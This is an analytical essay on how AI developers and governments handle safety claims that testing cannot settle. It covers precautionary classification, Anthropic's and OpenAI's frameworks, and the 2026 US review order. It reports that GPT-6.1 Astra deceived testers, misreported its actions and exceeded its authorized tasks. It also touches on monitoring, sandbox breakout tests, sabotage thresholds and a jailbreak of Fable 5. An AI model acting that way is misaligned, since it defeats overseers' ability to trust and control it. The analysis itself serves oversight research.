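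In this model, more testing isn't always a good sign. Firms with the best private information and good early results submit first, so a product submitted after many experiments may come from a firm that had reason to worry. How the regulator should interpret a delay depends on the cost of testing. After a short period of testing, bad approvals are more likely for firms that can test cheaply, usually the larger ones. After a long period, they are more likely for firms that find testing expensive, because the regulator takes the expense as a sign of confidence. Carpenter and Ting found consistent support for these predictions about bad approvals in FDA decisions on new drugs. The leading AI laboratories can run most automated tests cheaply, so by this logic a quick submission from one of them deserves extra scrutiny. This inference is extrapolated from drugs, and a cautious reviewer would want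 to see it confirmed for AI.

### What each default rewards

In both models, nothing reaches the market until someone approves it. Under release by default, a product goes out unless the reviewer objects by a deadline, so the developer can release it whenever the reviewer learns too little in time. More evidence can then only put the release at risk. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a firm does no research if the evaluator is already confident enough to approve. Release by default puts nearly every developer in that position, so it rewards a submission with little evidence, or a large submission that arrives late and takes weeks to check.

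Reputation and the fear of lawsuits encourage developers to disclose more, and some publish a great deal that no rule requires. But a developer that submits little gains time over one that submits a lot. A reviewer with a 30-day window, like the one in the American voluntary scheme, can't easily tell whether a file shows no problems because there are none or because the developer submitted too little evidence to reveal them.

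Refusal by default gives the developer a strong reason to supply evidence, but it worsens the reviewer's incentives. A reviewer who releases a dangerous product will probably be blamed in public, while few of the people who would have benefited from an earlier release will ever know it. Suppose the reviewer feels the full harm of 100 but only a tenth of the loss from delay, 0.2 instead of 2. The break-even probability of harm then falls from 2% to 0.2%. The reviewer will prefer to wait in many cases where release would be better for everyone else, and under this default, waiting requires no decision that anyone could later criticize.

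Two drug cases that Carpenter and Ting describe show that harm from a bad approval can be easier to see than harm from a late one. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, and an FDA epidemiologist's memorandum suggested that its use instead of similar drugs had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths over about five years. Critics of the agency point to its late approval of a beta-blocker, a type of heart drug. By one estimate, the delay caused over 10,000 American deaths a year, but Carpenter and Ting caution that this estimate lacked a rigorous method and that they know of no replication. Deaths from a late approval are harder to count because they have to be calculated for people who didn't take the drug, whereas a bad approval leaves patients whose records someone can examine.

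Outside pressure can offset a reviewer's tendency to wait. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) models a regulator that keeps learning about a product under varying political pressure. Patients with a serious disease are often well organized, and in the 1990s advocates for people with HIV pushed hard for faster drug approval. For AI, the people best placed to complain about a delay are the developer and its business customers. Their complaints may be enough to hurry a reviewer, but they reflect those companies' own losses, which may be larger or smaller than the public's.

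A reviewer who can grant partial approval can reduce both kinds of mistake. Releasing the system to a few hundred vetted users makes H smaller if the claim is false and D smaller if it is true. It also eases the reviewer's fear of blame, since neither error can be total.

### Who should have to prove what

The loss formula doesn't determine who has to produce the evidence, and people disagree about that more than about the arithmetic. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies modern AI, wants developers to produce it. He made the proposal in a Guardian interview published on November 3, 2026, which Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* summarizes. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes him as asking companies to give "very good statistical evidence to an independent authority" that a model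 does more good than harm before they release it.

Hinton's best argument is the example of thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects in the 1950s and 1960s. Releasing a product and suing the maker afterwards does nothing for the people it has already harmed, and he says the big technology companies are asking for this approach. The developer also controls the model and the tests. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of a podcast interview from October, compares a company that judges its own product to an athlete who is also the referee.

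One objection to reviewing AI models like drugs is that the two are too different. Libnanews, a Lebanese news site, points out that a general model can do very different tasks and gain new tools after release, so a favorable verdict covers only the uses examined. A reviewer can approve particular uses and review the model again when its tools change. The harder problem is that no trial can provide statistical proof about very rare catastrophes, so a rule that requires such proof would force reviewers to reject every model.

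Cost is another objection. ifeng's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) reports that in the October interview Hinton put the cost of convincing the FDA at around a billion dollars and said that AI should face at least such a requirement. Only the largest laboratories could pay that. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a higher submission cost even increases bad approvals, because the regulator takes the firm's willingness to pay as a sign of quality.

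Still, Hinton's standard is less extreme than "prove that it is safe". It requires more good than harm, so by the figures above, a product worth 50 with a possible harm of 100 could meet it with a p of up to 33%. The proposal is strict because of who carries the burden of proof and how good the evidence has to be. A regulator could keep the burden on the developer and accept a structured argument where statistics can't settle the question.

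Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, describe the opposing view, which they associate with Adam Thierer's phrase "permissionless innovation". Under this approach, government enforces existing laws, encourages voluntary standards, and otherwise allows products to be released unless someone shows that they are dangerous. The argument for it is that new technologies have usually brought a net benefit in the long run, and governments have been bad at predicting which ones would not. Winter and Bullock think that barriers to nuclear power probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. They also observe that regulatory regimes are hard to change once in place. This weakens the claim that a delay is always reversible, because a legal presumption against release may last for decades even if a reviewer can lift an individual delay quickly.

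Winter and Bullock reject this view for the most powerful systems. They argue that its supporters tacitly assume AI won't become very capable. Hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons until someone had shown a problem, and a transformative AI system might have comparable military uses. In a staged review, the fact that no one has refuted a claim also reveals little about the model, because the outsider who has to show the danger has only a few days of access and the person with the best evidence gains from keeping quiet.

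Winter and Bullock recommend avoiding heavy regulation for now while spending almost without limit on the government's ability to test, obtain information and act. In the loss calculation, this spending raises s and lowers D, since a well-equipped reviewer can settle more claims in less time. It improves every later decision under any burden of proof. But it takes years, as Winter and Bullock stress, and a reviewer still has to decide what to do with a claim that is open today.

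The burden of proof could instead depend on the size of the possible harm. The reviewer would still have to prove small harms, but a developer whose product might cause a disaster would have to show that it won't. This fits the loss calculation best, because the break-even falls from 17% to 0.02% as H goes from 10 to 10,000, so a doubt that hardly matters for one claim can decide another. The European Union's version of the precautionary principle, as Winter and Bullock describe it, comes close to this approach because it weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of failing to regulate.

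The argument breaks down if H is infinite. Some scholars treat the extinction of life as an infinite harm, which makes the break-even zero, so no product with any chance of causing extinction could ever be released. Winter and Bullock answer that the benefits may be just as unlimited, since a powerful AI system might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that restraint in democracies may not reduce the danger if authoritarian states continue. The first answer is logically sound, because the formula gives no result when the stakes on both sides are unlimited. The second depends on facts about other countries that a reviewer of a single model can't establish. In practice, reviewers will have to use large but finite numbers and accept that people will argue about them.

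A burden of proof that shifts with the possible harm can also be circular, because the harm depends on what the model can do, and that may be the claim in dispute. A developer who says that its model is too weak to be dangerous is using an unproven claim to ask for a lighter burden. The reviewer can avoid much of this problem by setting the burden according to the subject of the claim, before anyone tests the model. The developer would then have to prove any claim that its model can't help build a biological weapon, however low the first scores were, while the reviewer would have to prove a complaint about clumsy translations.

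## What have AI developers done when they could not rule a danger out?

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter protections before it had determined whether the model was capable enough to need them. This is called precautionary classification, in which a developer treats a system as if it had a dangerous capability because nobody can rule the capability out. The developer can then release the model before anyone has established whether it has the capability.

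Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Before activating ASL-3, Anthropic had run all its models under ASL-2, which covers training a model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and preventing opportunistic theft of its weights. ASL-3 adds defences against sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic explained at the time of activation that the policy required ASL-3 both for a model that had reached a capability threshold and for one that the company had not yet determined was sufficiently far below a threshold.

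That rule dated from October 2024. Before then, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had relied on tests specified in advance, which could miss new risks or indicate danger too early. The new rule required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic had determined that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Opus 4, did not need ASL-3, but warned that the next models might. It ruled out the need for anything above ASL-3 for Opus 4, but left open whether the model's ability to help with weapons called for ASL-3.

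Anthropic's main new safeguard was a set of classifiers that monitor users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow class of weapons information. It also paid outsiders to look for ways past the classifiers, and planned to train new ones on variations of any attack that worked. It protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, and the unusual traffic could reveal the theft.

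These protections had deliberate gaps. The classifiers target extended help with building a weapon and are not meant to block single facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin. In the same month, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It argued that the weapons danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to lead to this.

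Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. Nine months later, Anthropic still described the evidence on biological risk as ambiguous and had since strengthened the protections.

### OpenAI's rule for biology

OpenAI reached a similar point that summer. In June 2025 it warned that its models were approaching the "High" threshold for biology, and in July it released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). A model meets that threshold if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

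OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no separate verdict for an undecided capability. OpenAI first runs automated tests on a model, each with a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold for High capability. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results. If the model stayed below those scores, the group may conclude that it has not reached the threshold. Otherwise the group can find that the model has crossed it, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert testing or a study in a physical laboratory.

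A laboratory study takes months, so a company with a launch date has a practical reason to accept the High rating and install the safeguards. The framework also encourages this, because OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do and starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding.

But this makes the rating harder to interpret, because "High" can mean either that OpenAI found the capability or that it was being careful. In December 2025 the company told Axios that it was planning as though each new model could be High in cybersecurity. It later referred to a model released in February 2026 as the first it "treated as" High in that field. A reader who wants to know what such a model can do has to read the test results.

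### Why precaution became harder to sustain

A developer that classifies a model at a higher safety level as a precaution still has to determine whether the model needs the level above that. Anthropic could place Opus 4 under ASL-3 without deciding whether it needed ASL-3, but only because it could rule out the need for the next level. As models improve, the developer eventually has to rule out the next threshold too, and its safeguards may be much more expensive.

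Anthropic had doubts about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, and it acknowledged that ruling this out took more subjective judgment than it would like. Its policy required an affirmative case about misalignment for any model that crossed that threshold. Anthropic therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was a form of precaution, since the company did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required without conceding that the model had crossed it.

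Two weeks later, on February 24, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Its post announcing version 3 described a "zone of ambiguity" in which models had clearly approached a threshold but nobody could establish whether they had passed it. Anthropic gave the example of biology, where high scores on quick tests did little to settle the question and more powerful models had appeared by the time laboratory trials finished.

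Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other developers and governments to act. Its precautionary approach worked inside the company, but "we can't rule it out" was a weak argument for asking others to accept burdens. The company also attributed the change to political opposition to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the higher safety levels alone. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

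Anthropic separated the measures it planned to take regardless of its competitors from those it thought the whole industry should take, and it stopped committing to the second group unilaterally. It rejected the option of keeping the old structure and defining the higher levels so that it would easily meet them, because that would have violated the policy's spirit.

### What the new policy does with an undecided threshold

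Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has no general rule that an undecided threshold counts as crossed. What happens depends on the danger:

| Danger | Treatment while the answer is unclear |
|---|---|
| People with basic technical training making known types of chemical or biological weapon | Anthropic maintains protections at least as strong as ASL-3, with no provision for removing them |
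| Well-funded teams developing new chemical or biological weapons | No specific rule; Anthropic plans to extend ASL-3-style protections to more uses at this threshold |
| AI systems sabotaging important work | The threshold covers systems for which serious sabotage is merely plausible |
| AI automating the work of large research teams | The threshold is met only if Anthropic determines that it is |

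For known weapons, the precaution of May 2025 has become a standing arrangement, so Anthropic no longer needs a verdict on the danger to justify it. The sabotage threshold allows for doubt by covering systems that companies rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets, if they could plausibly do lasting damage. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry argue that such systems won't do this damage. The argument can be simple at first, but Anthropic expects it to become more demanding as the risk becomes harder to rule out. Anthropic itself plans to describe its systems, its monitoring and the overall risk in its regular reports.

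For automated research, by contrast, Anthropic treats the threshold as crossed only if it determines either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI progress has dramatically accelerated. The second test requires progress at double the earlier rate, with automation as a plausible cause. In July Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. It admitted that the threshold had been hard to put into practice.

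Several other duties depend on that determination. A model is "highly capable" only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the automated-research threshold. An outside review of the company's risk report is mandatory only if the report covers such a model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that an outside reader couldn't judge its conclusions. (The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review.)

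Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if necessary when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the catastrophic risk. The promise therefore applies only when both the model's capability and the competitors' position are fairly clear. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information about its competitors. It remains free to pause in other circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so.

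When Anthropic cannot decide whether it has crossed a threshold, it must still cover that threshold in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. For each danger, it must estimate the risk left after safeguards, discuss whether it believes it has crossed the relevant threshold, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. Failing to reach a verdict triggered safeguards under the old policy, but at the automated-research threshold it now leads to an explanation and a judgment by these two executives.

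### A doubt that ended in a verdict

OpenAI's rules for the "Critical" level were stricter than its rules for "High". The April 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, the update was unfinished. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

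OpenAI responded to the doubt by pausing work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, while other work continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that many research jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more isolated systems, and that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Under the monitoring procedure, if an alarm points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity.

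That month, Anthropic took the view that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies relied on safeguards to manage uncertain dangers, but OpenAI slowed down while it built some of them.

OpenAI resolved the doubt by designating Astra Critical, but some uncertainty about the safeguards remained after it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. On September 9, the company revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

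### GPT-6.1 Astra: a claim that failed

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 it announced that it would hold the model back. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users what it had done. The model was, however, less likely than earlier ones to give up when a task became difficult.

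Drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose its actions. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking first. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not identify.

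Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 posed a danger and added safeguards in case it did, whereas OpenAI had seen the unwanted behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had built monitors to stop unauthorized actions by the earlier Astra, and could have argued that they would contain the new model too. But it had already written that such monitors could not replace good alignment as models became more capable, and its September decision was consistent with that position.

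The available accounts don't give the required scores or the model's results, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell. If the margin was small, the result may have been close to inconclusive. News outlets also disagreed about the decision, with Free Press Journal reporting that OpenAI had abandoned the release and Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) calling it a delay.

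### Reviews between stages

In November, OpenAI described its wider procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Development has three stages: research, where the company trains and tests models in isolated environments; internal deployment, where employees use them for practical work; and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the protections as a whole are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access.

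OpenAI's protections for a model change with the evidence about its alignment. During training, when OpenAI knows least about that alignment, it relies on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the environment. As a model gains wider access, its alignment and the controls built into the product matter more. A doubt about alignment that is tolerable in research can therefore be unacceptable at release.

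OpenAI says it has paused training and held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This amounts to refusal by default, since a model does not advance without a favourable review. It keeps a deadline from cutting the review short, but only if the company is willing to miss a launch date. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that OpenAI is sometimes willing to do so.

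On the day it announced the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

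### Does precaution just put off the verdict?

One criticism of precautionary classification is that it never forces anyone to settle the claim. The case of Opus 4 supports this criticism. Anthropic had a stated reason to reach a verdict, which was that doing so could let it remove expensive protections, but nine months later it still had only ambiguous evidence on biology.

The earlier loss calculation shows why a developer may stop trying to find out whether a system is dangerous. With a harm of 100 and a loss of 2 from delay, the break-even chance of danger was 2%. If safeguards would prevent 90% of the harm, it rises to 17%. A developer who puts the chance at 5% should therefore wait without the safeguards and release with them. Safeguards make a definite answer less valuable, so nobody has much reason to fund the work of getting one.

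That can be a sensible result. If the safeguards work and have few drawbacks, users get the model sooner and lose little if the danger turns out to be imaginary. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that the safeguards prevent 90% of the harm. If they prevent only half, the break-even is about 4%, and the same developer should wait. A claim about how well the safeguards work is itself a safety claim and needs its own evidence.

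In the Astra case, OpenAI tightened security while the question was open and still answered it, which shows that precaution doesn't have to prevent a verdict. This was probably possible because testers can try a cyberattack directly, which they can't do with a biological attack. For biology, a fixed deadline might make the verdict less honest, but a developer could still commit to a date for re-examining the claim and to a list of the evidence that would change its mind.

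The criticism applies more strongly beyond Anthropic. The company's safeguards protect people only from its own models, and an unresolved claim about one model gives other developers little reason to add safeguards to theirs. Anthropic conceded this in its February account.

### The developer as judge

A second criticism is that the company with the most to gain from a release decides whether the evidence is good enough. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk report, then share it with the board and the trust. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the decision to go ahead depends largely on a comparison with the risks from other companies' models.

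In their defence, both companies have made decisions against their immediate commercial interests. OpenAI designated its own model Critical and withheld the next one. This shows that self-review can reach unwelcome conclusions, but not how often it misses a danger. Outsiders see which models a company holds back, but rarely learn how close the released models came to being held back too.

Both companies have also given outsiders more access. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can object if the company redacts too much from the public version, and the trust must approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of chief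 executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Apollo's terms help show how independent such an assessor is. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI examining four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that the company could detect reasoning behind such subversion. Apollo will publish its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

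Those terms make it harder to drop an unresolved claim from the record, but they don't change who decides whether to release the model. An assessor can report that a claim is unresolved, and the model can still go on sale. The same is true for government testers who get access only by agreement.

### Looser rules for less certain evidence

The most serious criticism is that developers loosened their commitments just as their tests became less able to show that models were safe. Anthropic's old policy put the burden of proof on the company, but for the automated-research threshold, that burden now falls on whoever thinks the model has crossed it.

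Anthropic replies that the old commitment was weaker than it looked. The commitment left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined, and one company may be unable to provide some of the protections Anthropic had in mind. Anthropic also argues that if it had stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would have set the pace. It kept the ASL-3 protections and now publishes more about its risks than the old policy required.

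That reply is persuasive about safeguards that no single company could build, but it does less to justify the change in the burden of proof. Anthropic could have admitted that it couldn't promise the strongest security and still required outside review when a result was unclear, since arranging a review is well within its power. Under the current policy, review becomes mandatory only after the company has decided whether a model has crossed the threshold, which is the question on which an outside opinion would help most.

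OpenAI's framework also allows weaker safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, but it sets tighter conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI's planned rewrite of the framework is harder to judge. The company has good reason to revise a document written largely before these dangers were real, and the rules it adopted in August were stricter in practice than the rules they supplemented. But it wrote the August rules while deciding what to do with a particular model, which is what fixing rules in advance is supposed to prevent.

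Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, observe that new laws increasingly build such frameworks into their reporting requirements. Where a law holds a company to its own framework, the company may change its legal obligations by rewriting its rule for unclear evidence.

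## What happens when a government review of an AI model runs out of time?

In the United States, the written rules let the developer release the model if a review runs out of time. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, invites developers to show the government their most capable models early but gives officials no power to hold back a release. Within four weeks, however, the government had issued a directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models and had asked OpenAI to limit a launch, so the outcome of an inconclusive review can't be reliably predicted from the order alone.

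### The order, clause by clause

Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has three parts. The first directs several agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials. The benchmark concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model could not be covered because of its knowledge of biological viruses, for example.

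The second part asks the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under this framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. Under the third part, none of this may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

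The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public usually gets the model later still, so its wait can exceed 30 days, as Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026) point out in a law firm's guide, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. They add that a developer who declines to take part risks its business and reputation but breaks no law, and that the order gives officials no way to stop a launch.

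A developer who takes part gets no enforceable deadline. Under its closing provisions, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company could not use it to sue for release on day 31.

### What the order leaves out

The order has no rule for when the 30 days begin. They could start when the developer offers access, when the NSA designates the model, or when testers have a working copy. They end on the date the developer chooses for releasing the model to partners. Because "up to 30 days" sets no minimum, a developer who hands over a model five days before that date has arguably complied.

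The order also gives no grounds for extending the period and doesn't say whether a new version of the model restarts it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a neutral briefing for Congress, warns that coverage could have gaps if developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to identify the risks.

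A claim can remain unresolved at two points. First, the benchmark may not show whether a model has crossed the threshold for coverage. If officials treat an undecided model as not covered, it skips the 30 days of access, even though it may be just as dangerous as one that barely qualifies. Second, the government may have a covered model for the full 30 days and still not know whether its safeguards hold. The order provides for access and for sharing assessments with developers "as appropriate", but it doesn't require a finding on the safeguards, so release doesn't depend on one.

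### From 90 days to 30

According to accounts leaked in May 2026, a draft order would have had the government ask for AI models 90 days before their public launch. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* cites a CNN report that some companies involved wanted 14 days instead. Trump dropped that draft and in June signed a version with a 30-day period. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would also have made the review mandatory.

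The cut may be smaller than it looks, because the period in the leaked accounts ran until the public launch, while the period in the signed order runs only until the release to partners. If partners get the model a month before the public, the government will have had it for about 60 days by the public launch, but still only 30 days before anyone else.

OpenAI's work on Astra gives a rough idea of what each review window would allow. The company needed 25 days to settle its open claim about cyber capability, with its own staff and full access. A 14-day window would have ended before then. Thirty days would have been just enough for a government team with comparable staff and access, which outside testers rarely have. A short window is easier to defend for cyber capabilities than for biology, where even 90 days would be tight for a laboratory trial.

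### The shutdown of Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Three days later, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from accessing either model. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, calls this the first time a government intervention had suspended general access to a model.

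The models had already been through a review of sorts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic warned at launch that somebody probably would eventually find one.

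Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then ran the exploit task on eight other models, including older and weaker ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

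If that is right, the Amazon report refuted only the claim that Fable's safeguards stop every jailbreak, which Anthropic had never made. It did not refute the narrower claim that the safeguards keep Fable from giving attackers anything they couldn't get from other models. The government may have had further evidence or applied a stricter standard, but it published neither, so most of what outsiders know about the technical dispute comes from Anthropic, the company under restriction.

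The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Users regained access to Fable on July 1, nineteen days after losing it. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research.

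It is hard to tell which of these ended the controls. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", which suggests that the government's testers had thought well of the old ones. In his letter of June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to "significant progress" in the negotiations and to Anthropic's commitment to work on protocols for security assessments. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a "fragile truce". A negotiated settlement like this one can put a model back on sale without anyone deciding whether the claim is true.

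A developer that reaches its launch date without an objection can still face government intervention. In this case, the government intervened three days after launch under a separate legal power, even though officials had taken part in the testing before launch.

### GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6, whose strongest version is called Sol. The company announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it would begin with a limited preview at the government's request. It said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users and people defending computer systems.

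Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the preview. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says it covered about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. Approval would amount to a licence for each customer, while sharing could be little more than a notification.

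The review concerned OpenAI's claim that Sol's cyber capability fell below the company's Critical threshold. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol had found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it had not produced a complete working exploit on its own under the conditions tested. OpenAI conceded that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for releasing the model in phases. Testing continued during the preview.

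On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. The public record does not show whether officials had become convinced that Sol was below the threshold or had only found nothing alarming.

The length of this review depends on when it started. By June 26, OpenAI had been previewing the model with the government for about a month. If the review started with those previews, 30 days had more or less run out when the restricted launch began, and the restriction was an extension. If it started on June 26, it took 12 days. Neither count is official, because the framework that might have defined how to count was not due until August.

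Limiting the launch was a form of partial approval, and still a reasonable way to handle an unresolved claim. But nobody had published a condition for ending the limits, so OpenAI's customers could not know whether they would wait two weeks or two months.

### The secret framework

On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). Companies met at the White House the next day and agreed to the arrangement. According to Fortune (2026), the administration did not plan to publish it, which left the public and much of the industry guessing about the thresholds, the models covered and the list of trusted partners. In another Fortune article (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for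 such an important technology.

*Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (The Blaze, 2026) repeats some details of the framework that leaked to Axios. The framework reportedly covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. Models under review are kept in secure environments, and the developer's own employees face limits on using them during the 30-day cycle.

If the leak is accurate, the limit on employees' use of the model extends the review to internal use. The developer also loses some of the model's help with its research for each day of review, so companies will press harder for a quick end. The exemption for open models is harder to justify on grounds of risk, since nobody can recall published weights after a mistaken release.

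The framework may well contain a rule for inconclusive tests, but outsiders couldn't check. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) was still asking in mid-October which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for the UK institute, which has tested several American models before release.

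### The dispute over deadlines

Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, accepts that a government can reasonably review such models before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, asks for a fixed maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model by default. To keep restricting it, the government would have to invoke a defined legal authority and state its basis for doing so.

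This puts the burden of proof for an undecided claim on the government once the deadline has passed. But powers to restrict a product usually depend on evidence of danger, and reviewers of an undecided claim don't have enough of it. De Mooy partly answers this objection, since she would let the government order a limited delay to collect more evidence. Reviewers can keep testing only if they act before the deadline, so a developer gains by answering questions slowly unless the review period pauses while reviewers wait for the answers.

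The loss calculation suggests when that limited delay is worthwhile. If the harm is 100, the loss from delay is 2, and the claim has a 5% chance of being false, more testing is worthwhile when it has at least a 38% chance of settling the matter. A reviewer who needs one more week to finish a run of attacks would probably meet that threshold, but one who is waiting for a new science of elicitation would not.

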